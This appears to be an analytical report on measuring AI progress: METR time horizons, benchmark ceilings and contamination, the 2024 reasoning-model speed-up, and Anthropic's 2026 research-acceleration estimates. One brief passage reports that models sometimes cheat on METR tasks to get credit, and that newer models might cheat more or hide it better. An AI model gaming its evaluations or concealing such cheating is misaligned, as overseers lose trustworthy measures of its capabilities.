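METR thinks the new suite is better, so forecasters have good reason to use its slope. But the drop from 165 days to 131 isn't evidence that AI sped up. A forum post about the revision, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, says horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The old tasks also show tenfold growth a year since 2024, so that contrast doesn't depend on the revision.

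Scores can change even when the tasks stay the same. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. It had estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes (about 5.3 hours) in January, but by October its data file gave about 4.9 hours, or 8% less, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

### Ceilings

The time horizon has no built-in maximum, but METR's hardest tasks take people only about 30 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. When few of those are left, each one has a large effect on the estimate.

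Suppose a suite has ten tasks of 16 hours each, and the success rate falls with task length as quickly as in the earlier four-task example (β = 0.81). The results on these tasks alone would give the following horizons:

| Tasks solved | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 16 hours |
| 6 of 10 | 26 hours |
| 7 of 10 | 46 hours |
| 8 of 10 | 89 hours |
| 9 of 10 | 241 hours |
| 10 of 10 | No upper limit |

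One extra success multiplies the horizon by 1.7 in the middle of the range and by 2.7 near the top. The real fit is steadier because it also uses shorter tasks, but it has the same problem. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours (the figure he remembered) to 8 or 20 hours.

Repeating the same tasks helps less than one might expect, because a model tends to solve a task every time or never. In their reanalysis of METR's results, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs had the same result throughout, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent.

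On 8 May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It estimated the model's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval runs from 0.8 to 3.5 doublings above Opus 4.5. If the two models are about five months apart, the doubling time between them could be between six weeks and six months, and uncertainty in Opus 4.5's score widens that range further. The result is consistent with both a dramatic speed-up and almost no change from the long-run trend.

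A ceiling can also hide a real speed-up. Suppose three successive models have true horizons of 16, 45 and 128 hours, but METR can report only "at least 16 hours" for each. A chart that plots them all at 16 shows progress stopping. Leaving them out also hides the speed-up, because they are the models that would show it. The right approach is to treat each result as a lower limit, as medical researchers do with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and to measure the slope on a harder test.

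Harder tests are expensive. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so by Lee's calculation one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs to take on such a task.

### METR's November 2026 update

In November 2026, METR tried to raise the ceiling of its task suite with an update by Kinniment and colleagues. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the old suite. The update also adds a new index, the MCI, alongside the time horizon. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

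The new long tasks raise the ceiling, but their lengths are less certain because METR has estimated how long people would need for them. Difficulty also may not rise evenly with length beyond 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and they warn that longer tasks could contain another flat stretch or an unusually steep one. Steady progress could look like a sudden jump on a flat stretch, where a small gain in ability lets a model complete much longer tasks, or like a stall on a steep one.

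Nguyen and Fithian check for such flat stretches by estimating each task's difficulty from the models' results and plotting it against human time. When they plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them to minutes, the result was almost identical to METR's horizons after rescaling. METR's straight-line assumption had apparently smoothed over the flat stretch, so the existing chart may track ability better than it tracks human time. This might not hold for longer tasks.

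Forecasters also can't extend the old trend line with MCI scores until they have scores on both measures for a good number of models, for the same reason as with the January revision.

### Training aimed at the test

Companies can raise a score by training on tasks like those in the benchmark. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, argues that this could easily happen with time horizons. The post counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for leading models at the time, so solving one or two more would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. Most of these involved cybersecurity or machine learning, and OpenAI had said it was targeting these skills in its Codex models. Companies can also buy such training tasks from outside suppliers.

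The post doesn't accuse companies of trying to improve their position on METR's chart, and they have ordinary commercial reasons to train these skills. Such training would still make the chart's trend line steepen more than the trend in general ability. But if a company trains on a skill at a constant rate, the effect is part of both the old slope and the new one. Training can explain a bend only if it became more focused on the benchmark's tasks.

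One check is whether a model's gains carry over to new work that nobody could have trained on. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores, so a high score doesn't show that a model can work to that standard. But one round of tests can't show whether the ECI has been rising faster than the models' ability to do real work. Epoch AI would have to give the same tasks to several generations of models to find out.

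Leaked test questions distort scores more directly, because a model can memorise the answers. Suppose a model would normally score 70%, but a quarter of the questions were in its training data. If it gets all of those right and 70% of the rest, it scores 77.5%. On the GPQA Diamond line from GPT-4o to o3, that gain in logits would equal two to three months of progress. A leak like this produces a level shift, and the slope stays higher only if the leaked share keeps growing.

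Questions written after a model's training ended are the best test for leaks. Errors in a benchmark's answer key can also reveal them. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, according to Lee, so a model that hasn't seen the answers can't score much above 93%. A score of 98% would suggest that the model had learned the answer key, including its errors.

METR keeps some of its tasks private and requires companies that host open models for its tests not to retain the data. It also uses software, then several human reviewers, to find runs in which a model got credit by cheating, and rescores them. If newer models cheat more often or hide it better, the runs that reviewers miss could still make the trend line too steep.

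### More computation and better tools

A model can often do better if it uses more computation on each answer. Costa notes that tests with a fixed computation budget can understate a model's ability or even change how models rank. If budgets grow from one release to the next, part of the trend line's slope comes from the extra computation per answer. That progress is real for someone who can pay for it, but it may slow once the cost becomes too high.

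We can roughly estimate this effect from the ECI, because some of its records belong to "pro" versions of models, which use extra computation. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, o3-pro is 0.4 points above o3, GPT-5 Pro is 0.3 above GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 Pro is 1.8 above GPT-5.2. Removing the first two from the nine-model line, and replacing the third with GPT-5.2, reduces the slope only from 13.1 points a year to 12.8. This estimate leaves out any growth in computation among the standard versions. To measure that, testers would have to run old and new models at several matched computation budgets.

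The software used to test a model can also affect its measured time horizon. When METR revised its tasks, it also moved from its own testing system, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. METR ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. In Inspect, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and o3's from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. The doubling time between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5 was 113 days in Vivaria and 102 in Inspect.

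Some of that difference is luck, since a model's results vary between runs. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, but on the new tasks the two evaluation systems gave nearly the same horizons. METR had run the same models in both systems, so it could conclude that the change of system had a relatively small effect on its revised estimates.

Keeping the setup fixed can miss real progress. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the practical improvement in AI programming between April and December 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, the software that Anthropic and OpenAI provide for their models to work in, and that METR's chart missed it because METR didn't test them. METR now lists both among the setups it may choose for a model, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions research on how such software affects time horizons. A chart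 of models and a chart of complete products could reasonably have different slopes, so it would be a mistake to switch from one to the other partway along a trend line.

### Dates and missing models

Epoch AI interpolated its data to correct for more frequent releases, which can have a sizeable effect. The leading model is three months old on average if companies release one every six months, but only half a month old if they release one every month. Moving from the first schedule to the second adds two and a half months of progress, or about 2.7 ECI points, to the best available score. If the move happens over one year, the score rises by almost 16 points that year instead of 13.

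More releases also create more chances for a lucky score to set a record. With measurement noise of 1.14 points, the higher-scoring of two equally capable models will score 0.6 points too high on average, and the highest-scoring of six will score 1.4 points too high. A trend line fitted to all main releases is less affected than one fitted only to records.

Gaps in testing can also look like a change of trend. METR warns that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026 the chart had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and Metavert found no later update to the page when it checked in October. If testers skip the first model to reach a certain level, progress appears late on the chart and then catches up suddenly. A forecaster should list the missing models next to the trend line and check how they did on other tests before announcing that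 the trend has changed.

Even a complete chart plots models by release date, but companies finish them earlier. METR (2026) dates its observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, 47 days before the model's release on 9 November. The ECI line normally rises 1.7 points in that time.

The delay between finishing a model and releasing it affects the trend line's slope only if the delay changes. Suppose a company completes a series of models over twelve months while the delay shrinks by three months. The models come out over nine months, so progress appears a third faster. If the delay grows by three months instead, progress appears a fifth slower, which could hide a real speed-up. Where companies or outside testers report when a version was finished, forecasters can refit the line to those dates.

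### What the public record can test

To find out whether a bend came from more computing power, a forecaster needs both the training compute and the capability score of the same models. Costa's audit, which covers evidence up to 12 August 2026, found training compute estimates for 43 of 62 selected models and METR horizons for 26, but both for only seven. All 35 models with publicly available weights had a compute estimate, but none had a horizon. Of the 27 closed models, 19 had no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026.

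The gap in compute data is therefore worst for the newest closed models, where forecasters most need the data. The missing figures may not follow the same pattern as the published ones, because companies choose what to disclose and their choices have changed over time.

Costa also found that 52 of the audit's 71 quantitative results (73%) came from METR, with the rest spread across 15 other sources. He measured this concentration by squaring each source's share of the results and adding the squares, which gives 0.542. The inverse, 1.85, is the number of equally large sources that would be just as concentrated.

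These figures probably exaggerate how much the whole field depends on METR, because Costa chose models partly for a planned study of compute and time horizons, and says the sample is not a census. But the 52 results are less independent than they look. Their number matches a count of one 50% and one 80% horizon for each of the 26 models, and METR derives both horizons from the same fitted curve.

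### Why two indices can share one mistake

Agreement between several measures is much better evidence than one measure, but only if their errors are different. Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison found strong evidence of acceleration on three of its four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The ECI also includes mathematics benchmarks, so if those became easier for a reason unrelated to general ability, both indices could change trend at once. The ECI and Anthropic's AECI also share benchmarks, so the same could happen to them.

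The effect on the evidence can be large. In the earlier example, an alarm raised the probability of a speed-up from 20% to 37%, assuming that the test catches 90% of real accelerations and gives a false alarm 38% of the time. If a second index with independent errors also sounds an alarm, the probability rises to 58%:

0.37 × 0.90 / (0.37 × 0.90 + 0.63 × 0.38) ≈ 58%

Suppose the two indices share so many benchmarks that when the first gives a false alarm, the second also gives one 80% of the time. Replacing 0.38 with 0.80 gives only 40%, so the second alarm adds almost no information.

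A forecaster can test whether a bend in the trend depends on the choice of benchmarks by dividing them into two separate groups, building an index from each, and looking for the bend in both. If it appears in only one group, the cause is probably in those tests or in the skills they measure. The two results still aren't fully independent, because both indices include the same models. Training that rewards answers a program can check could raise scores on both, since most benchmarks are marked that way. Tests of work that needs human judgment are a better check, but so far they have too few results over time to form a trend line.

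## The speed-up of 2024 and how long it took to confirm

In 2024, AI capability began to rise faster on several measures. Researchers have documented this change of slope better than any other, and most estimates suggest progress became about twice as fast. They disagree about when the change began and what caused it, and they did not confirm it with formal tests until the end of 2025.

### How large was the change?

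| Measure and method | Slower rate | Faster rate | Slope ratio | Start of faster period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, bent line | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | 1.85 | April 2024 |
| Original capability scale, bent line | 0.352 units a year | 0.689 units a year | 1.95 | April 2024 |
| Time horizon, bent line | Not given | Not given | 1.4 | October 2024 |
| ECI, separate lines for reasoning and other models | 6.4 points a year | 14.2 points a year | 2.2 | September 2024 |
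| Time horizon, first published estimate | Doubling in 212 days | Doubling in 104 days | 2.0 | 2024 |
| Time horizon, old tasks | Doubling in 196 days | Doubling in 109 days | 1.8 | 2024 |
| Time horizon, revised tasks | Doubling in 196 days | Doubling in 89 days | 2.2 | 2024 |

Epoch AI fitted the bent lines to the ECI and to METR's time horizons, and describes the 1.85 as a 90% acceleration. The last three rows come from METR and from Kwa and colleagues. In those rows, the slower rate is an average since 2019 that includes the faster years, and the researchers chose 2024 as the start of the faster period instead of estimating it.

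Ho and colleagues made their estimate on the original capability scale. Their slopes convert to about 8.4 and 16.4 ECI points a year, almost the same as Epoch AI's. Both analyses use Epoch AI's collection of benchmark scores, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

Ho and colleagues had set the threshold for an acceleration at a slope ratio of 2, so this result of 1.95 did not count as one. The estimate is too imprecise to distinguish 1.95 from 2. When Epoch AI refitted its line to resampled data, the middle 90% of the slope ratios ran from 1.3 to 3.1.

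The date of the speed-up is also uncertain. Epoch AI's fit to METR's data places it in October 2024, while the forum analysis of METR's records places it in March 2024.

### A jump as well as a steeper line

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared reasoning models with other models on four measures. On three of them, it found that reasoning models had brought a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

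In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the trend line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini, and the line for other models stood at 132.6. That jump of 4.7 points equals almost nine months of progress at the older rate.

The evidence for the jump is stronger than the evidence for the doubled slope. GPT-4 makes the line for other models much shallower. Without it, the slope ratio falls from 2.2 to 1.3, but the jump is still 4.9 points. The claim that progress doubled in speed therefore depends heavily on treating the slow year after GPT-4 as normal.

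Older models give some support for a slow earlier rate. Epoch AI extended its bent-line analysis back to December 2021 and found a rate of 8.3 points a year before the bend. However, four of the six records before the bend fall within just over three months, between December 2021 and March 2022, and the 90% intervals for those four scores are 18 to 33 points wide.

### The WeirdML exception

The fourth measure, WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine learning problems, showed no speed-up. A single straight line fitted the results best. One explanation Epoch AI offers is that models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under such limits. Another is that only about a year of WeirdML data comes from before reasoning models, which makes a change of slope hard to detect.

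*WeirdML Time Horizons*, by the benchmark's creator, reaches a similar result after converting the scores into time horizons. Nobody had timed people on the tasks, so four AI models estimated how long a typical human researcher would need for each one. The horizon doubled every 4.8 months from June 2023 to February 2026, with no visible bend in 2024. The creator gives the absence of a bend little weight because only a couple of the scored models came out before the supposed bend.

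The individual results look more like a jump than a lasting speed-up:

| Period | Growth in WeirdML horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 24 minutes to 1.9 hours | 5.3 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-preview (September 2024) | 1.9 to 6.2 hours | 1.8 months |
| o1-preview to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 6.2 to 37.7 hours | 6.5 months |

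The horizon more than tripled with the first reasoning model and then grew no faster than before. But the uncertainty is large. The upper end of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 95% interval is 3.5 hours and the lower end of o1-preview's is 4.2 hours, so even the jump could be much smaller than threefold.

Epoch AI also warns that the three measures that sped up are concentrated in mathematics and programming. AI companies have deliberately worked on both, and progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check automatically.

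WeirdML complicates this account because it is also a programming test that a program can score. If Epoch AI's first explanation is right, a speed-up requires both tasks that are easy to check and models trained to work under the test's conditions.

### Who noticed, and when

People who looked at how developers trained reasoning models had reason to expect fast progress before any trend line showed it. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*, from early 2025, cited an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on reinforcement learning for its R1 model. Leading companies often spent tens of millions to pretrain a single model. The article therefore predicted much better results soon, as companies put more computing power into reinforcement learning.

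In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues wrote that growth in time horizons "may have accelerated in 2024". They had only six models from 2024 and 2025 and found the change hard to distinguish from noise, although it remained when they scored the tasks differently. They recommended a formal test for a change of slope. When they fitted the trend to only the newer models, the predicted date for AI to complete month-long tasks moved about two and a half years earlier.

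OpenAI released o3 the next month. A comment in the forum thread *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* noted that o3's time horizon of about an hour and a half was significantly above the long-term trend. The commenter calculated that if the horizon kept doubling every 3.5 months, it would reach 16 hours in another year, which would be too long for METR's tasks to measure. Claude Mythos Preview reached that limit about 13 months later.

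METR remained cautious for the rest of 2025. In its *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), it wrote that AI capabilities "may have recently advanced even faster than the long-term trend". In the NeurIPS version of their paper, at the end of the year, Kwa and colleagues still wrote only that the trend might have accelerated.

The first formal confirmations used data from late 2025. Ho and colleagues published their slope ratio of 1.95 in December, and Epoch AI's bent-line analysis covered models released up to that month. In January 2026, METR reported the faster doubling times since 2024 but described growth during 2025 as "consistent with historical trends". In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra recalled that she was still unsure that month which rate to use. Epoch AI's comparison of four measures followed in April.

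### Why confirmation took so long

Ho and colleagues' result came about 15 months after the first reasoning models, or about 20 months after the change if it began in April 2024. In their simulations, the same kind of test usually detected a doubled slope within two to three months.

Part of the delay occurred because forecasters in 2024 had neither of the two long-running scales that later showed the change. METR first published its time horizons in March 2025, and Ho and colleagues published their method nine months later.

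The simulations also had far more data. They included 60 new models a year and assumed that test results were available as soon as a model came out. In reality, only four reasoning models set ECI records in the first seven months. METR says that it may measure a model some time after its release and that it sometimes skips a model entirely.

Old scores were also much noisier than the simulated ones. A line fitted to the seven ECI records up to 9 April 2024, using the scores from Epoch AI's bent-line analysis, has a typical residual of 4.8 points, compared with about 1.2 assumed in the typical simulation. The 90% prediction band around this line is so wide that no record up to the end of 2025 falls outside it. For November 2025, the band runs from 127 to 158, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.

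A forecaster who ignored the models from before GPT-4 would instead have seen an alarm on 12 September 2024, the day o1-mini came out. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, five models set records between March 2023 and June 2024. The line through them predicts a score of 129.2 for o1-mini's release date, with a 90% band of 3.6 points on each side. o1-mini scored 136.6, which is above the band.

That alarm would not have shown whether progress had jumped once or become faster. By the time o3 came out in April 2025, the line through the first four record-setting reasoning models rose by 15.6 points a year, with a 90% interval of about 7 to 24. That interval barely excluded the old rate of 6.4 points a year, and it included the old rate calculated without GPT-4, which was 10.8.

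With ideal data, forecasters might have had reasonable evidence of a steeper slope after about seven months. That estimate is optimistic because it uses scores that nobody had at the time. Kwa and colleagues were reasonable to be cautious in March 2025. By December, nine reasoning models had set records and the interval had narrowed to 11.3 to 14.9 points a year, so there was much less reason to remain undecided.

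### Did reasoning models cause it?

The ECI's fitted bend comes five months before the first reasoning model was released, which is the obvious objection to crediting reasoning models with the speed-up. The 90% interval for the bend's date runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, ending more than three weeks before that release.

The early date of April could be an artifact of the method, because a bent line fitted to a sudden jump can bend before the jump happens. If we extend Epoch AI's line for reasoning models backwards, it meets the line for other models in early February 2024. So we would expect the fitted line to bend around April even if nothing changed until September.

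There is some evidence of an earlier change, though. The ECI record rose by 3.5 points, a rate of about 11 points a year, between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, neither of which was a reasoning model. But these scores are uncertain by several points, and the rise looks fast mainly because the record had hardly moved since GPT-4.

METR's data do not show the same early change. According to the scores in Epoch AI's analysis, the best time horizon rose from 8.6 minutes for GPT-4's November 2023 version to 18.7 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, doubling every 202 days, which is close to the long-run rate. Between o1 in December 2024 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the doubling time was 119 days. Each comparison uses two models whose scores have wide error ranges, but the results fit a change in late 2024 better than one in April.

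The speed-up may also have a broader cause than the models sold as reasoning models. Kwa and colleagues suggested that developers had trained models to take many steps towards a goal, using reinforcement learning that rewarded the final outcome. A developer could do some of this training before releasing a reasoning model. Epoch AI notes that heavier use of reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and written reasoning arrived within a few months of one another. A graph of scores against dates can't separate their effects.

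The distinction between reasoning and non-reasoning models is also unclear. Epoch AI points out that the non-reasoning version of Grok 3 did well on a mathematics competition, which suggests that its developer had trained it on reasoning models' answers. If other late non-reasoning models benefited in the same way, the trend line for non-reasoning models is too steep, and the comparison understates the effect of reasoning.

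The speed-up could be partly an artefact of the tests, as Lewis suspects for the ECI. This can't explain METR's result, because METR gave old and new models the same tasks and measured the tasks' difficulty by how long they take humans. But both the ECI and METR's measure favour work that a program can check. The commenter on o3 guessed that time horizons on such tasks would double every three to four months, while those on more realistic work would keep doubling every seven. Nobody has a long enough record of scores on realistic work to test this.

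Reasoning models, and the reinforcement learning used to train them, are still the most likely main cause of the speed-up. They explain the jump in September 2024, and the early date of the bend in the trend is weak evidence against them. The case is strongest for mathematics and software, the fields in which the measurements were made.

### The slowdown that forecasters expected

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, from May 2025, argued that if growth in reinforcement learning caused the speed-up, it might also have limited how long the speed-up could last. OpenAI had trained o3 with ten times as much reasoning compute as o1, and released it only four months after o1.

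DeepSeek had used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP for R1's reinforcement learning, while the largest training runs of any kind used more than 10^26, which is more than 150 times as much. If reasoning compute grew tenfold every three to five months, it would catch up with the largest runs within about a year. Its growth would then have to slow to the rate of total compute, roughly fourfold a year, and progress might slow as well.

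A forum writer made a similar forecast in early 2026, expecting time horizons to return to doubling every seven months by the end of that year or in 2027.

The ECI had shown no slowdown by June 2026, 13 months after Epoch AI's article. In Epoch AI's data, the record score rose by 12.4 points in the year to December 2025 and by 7.4 in the next six months, equivalent to about 15 points a year. This also counts against Kwa and colleagues' alternative suggestion that training in 2024 and 2025 gave a one-time boost, after which growth would slow.

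The forecast about compute may still have been right. Companies don't publish how much compute they use for reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't check whether its growth slowed. Epoch AI had also said that progress might continue anyway if it came mostly from better data or algorithms. OpenAI's base models began improving much faster in February 2026, which could have made up for smaller gains from reinforcement learning.

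## The speed-up at Anthropic in 2026 and the search for its cause

Anthropic's models began to improve faster in late 2025, about a year after the industry's speed-up with reasoning models. The first public sign came on 7 April 2026, when the company published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave only selected partners access because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws. The *System Card* (2026) introduced the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index, to watch for acceleration.

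### A bend in Anthropic's index

The AECI uses the same equation as the ECI. Anthropic fitted it to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and to hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. The two sets of results have few models and benchmarks in common, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with public ones. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score uncertain.

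Anthropic kept only its own models that had set a record on the index. It then fitted a line with one bend, placing the bend at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn. The slope after the bend was 1.86 to 4.3 times the slope before it, depending on where the bend was placed.

The range is wide because the second segment is short. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the company's old trend line, which rose by 13.6 points a year. The new line has to be 1.9 times as steep as the old one if it gained those extra points in six months, and 4.2 times as steep if it gained them in seven weeks.

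Anthropic repeated the analysis for each past release, using only the data available at the time, to see whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. It also repeated the analysis with groups of benchmarks and models removed. The size of the bend varied a lot across these checks. Anthropic still accepted that progress had sped up, but it gave four reasons for not accepting that AI had doubled the pace of its research.

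In interviews, the people who made the improvements said AI had not helped them much. This was the most direct evidence, but Anthropic conceded that it was also the evidence it could least support in public, because the details were sensitive. Anthropic also argued that any AI help in building Mythos Preview must have come from earlier, weaker models, so the bend in the trend couldn't show what Mythos Preview itself would contribute to its successors.

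The other two reasons concerned the model's usefulness. Technical staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic estimated that this sped up overall progress less than twofold, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that doubling the pace would require a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. The company had also looked into early reports that the model had made major research contributions by itself. The contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's plan.

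### One model far above the line, the next almost on it

Claude Opus 4.7, which also came out that spring, was only 1.0 point above the old line. That line rose 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of it and Opus 4.7 less than one month ahead.

If Anthropic's slope had doubled, the gap between new models and the old line would have grown by another 1.1 points a month. Instead, the gap shrank by almost five points with Opus 4.7, which made Mythos Preview look like an outlier. A chart of only record-setting models would not have shown this, because Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview.

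The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because Mythos Preview belonged to a new and larger family of models. Todd, reviewing the evidence that spring, noted that it cost about five times as much as earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times as large. Ho and colleagues' formula equates five times the training compute with about six months of ordinary progress, which is close to the actual lead. Todd also pointed out that Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and might just have caught up, and that one data point should barely change a forecaster's best guess of the trend.

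These leads also depend on the choice of date. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the system card. The old line rises 1.6 points in six weeks, which is more than Opus 4.7's lead.

In the spring of 2026, a larger training run could therefore explain the high score by itself. Forecasters had good reason to raise the probability of a lasting speed-up, but they needed scores from several more models to tell it from a one-time jump.

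### Evidence from outside the benchmarks

Todd's review also covered revenue, researchers' productivity and the price of computing power. These indicators are useful because faulty test questions or training aimed at benchmarks can't distort them the way they can distort benchmark scores. But each can rise for reasons other than faster AI progress.

The revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year. Most of this apparent acceleration could come from a change in the mix of companies. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased.

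Suppose one company earns $20 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns $2 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Todd's main question was therefore whether Anthropic could keep growing tenfold a year once it made up most of the total. The same effect can steepen the industry's capability trend line when a company whose models improve faster takes the lead.

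Revenue can also cause later progress, since companies spend it on computing power. A rise in the rental price of AI chips may mean that customers get more value from each chip, or just that factories can't make enough of them. Researchers' productivity is the measure closest to the suspected cause, but most of the evidence for it comes from staff describing their own work. The revenue figures were consistent with a speed-up in early 2026 but added little to the case for one.

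### A threshold at twice the old rate

The size of the speed-up also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In April 2026 the policy set a threshold that AI would cross if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically sped up AI progress, for example by doubling it. Anthropic wanted the threshold to trigger early in a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

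The threshold covers only acceleration caused by AI, so it would not apply if progress doubled because Anthropic hired more people or bought more chips. Anthropic therefore used the AECI mainly to rule out a speed-up, reasoning that if overall progress hasn't accelerated, AI can't have accelerated it. That inference fails if another input slows, because AI's help could offset the slowdown and leave the trend unchanged.

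The version in force since July 2026, which Cotra summarises, counts expected as well as observed progress, and it requires that AI be a plausible cause of the speed-up.

Well before the autumn, METR had found weaknesses in how Anthropic assessed this risk. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the model posed very little risk of this kind, but thought the report's evidence was inadequate. The staff survey was too small and its answer options too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could automate all of it.

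The April system card considered partial acceleration and included a survey of only 18 people. One thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four others gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic relied more on its own judgment than on the survey, and it judged that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones.

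Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less conviction, and that its best task-based tests had saturated. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products and systems. Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

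METR also read a private version of the report, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the differences. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

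METR was right about this. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any estimate of this kind, so "not yet by a factor of 2" made the result sound more settled than it was. The disagreement was about the pace of research, but in its review of the August report, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe.

### METR's assessment

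The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time.

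METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information, but METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

The scores of those unreleased models were a big advantage over the data outsiders had. METR could date the models by the day most of Anthropic's staff got access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), notes that with the public models alone, scores could have jumped once with Mythos and then continued to rise at the old rate. He argues that the internal models' scores rule this out. Those scores also raised the estimated slope ratio to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models.

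Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and would not have been surprised by a speed-up of around 1.3 or 3 times. Some specialists had expected a much smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

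The AECI gives different answers depending on the analysis:

| Analysis | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR's alternative methods | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR, with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos | 1.63 |
| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos and a ten-week delay | 1.69 |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range, from 1.1 to 2.9, comes from changing assumptions such as how difficulty is distributed among the tasks. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The distances between scores depend on these assumptions, so testing the same models more carefully would not narrow the range much.

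METR offers two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The industry's earlier speed-up may be another reason, since OpenAI's models were already improving quickly during most of METR's baseline period, and a comparison that includes them starts from a faster rate.

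The last two rows come from *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), in which a pseudonymous forum writer redrew METR's chart with other trend lines and left out the smaller Sonnet models. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit the data well. In another version, the new slope began ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for the model to affect research. These lines were fitted by eye to a handful of noisy scores, but they show that part of the 1.9 could be a one-time gain, with a slope still steeper than before afterwards.

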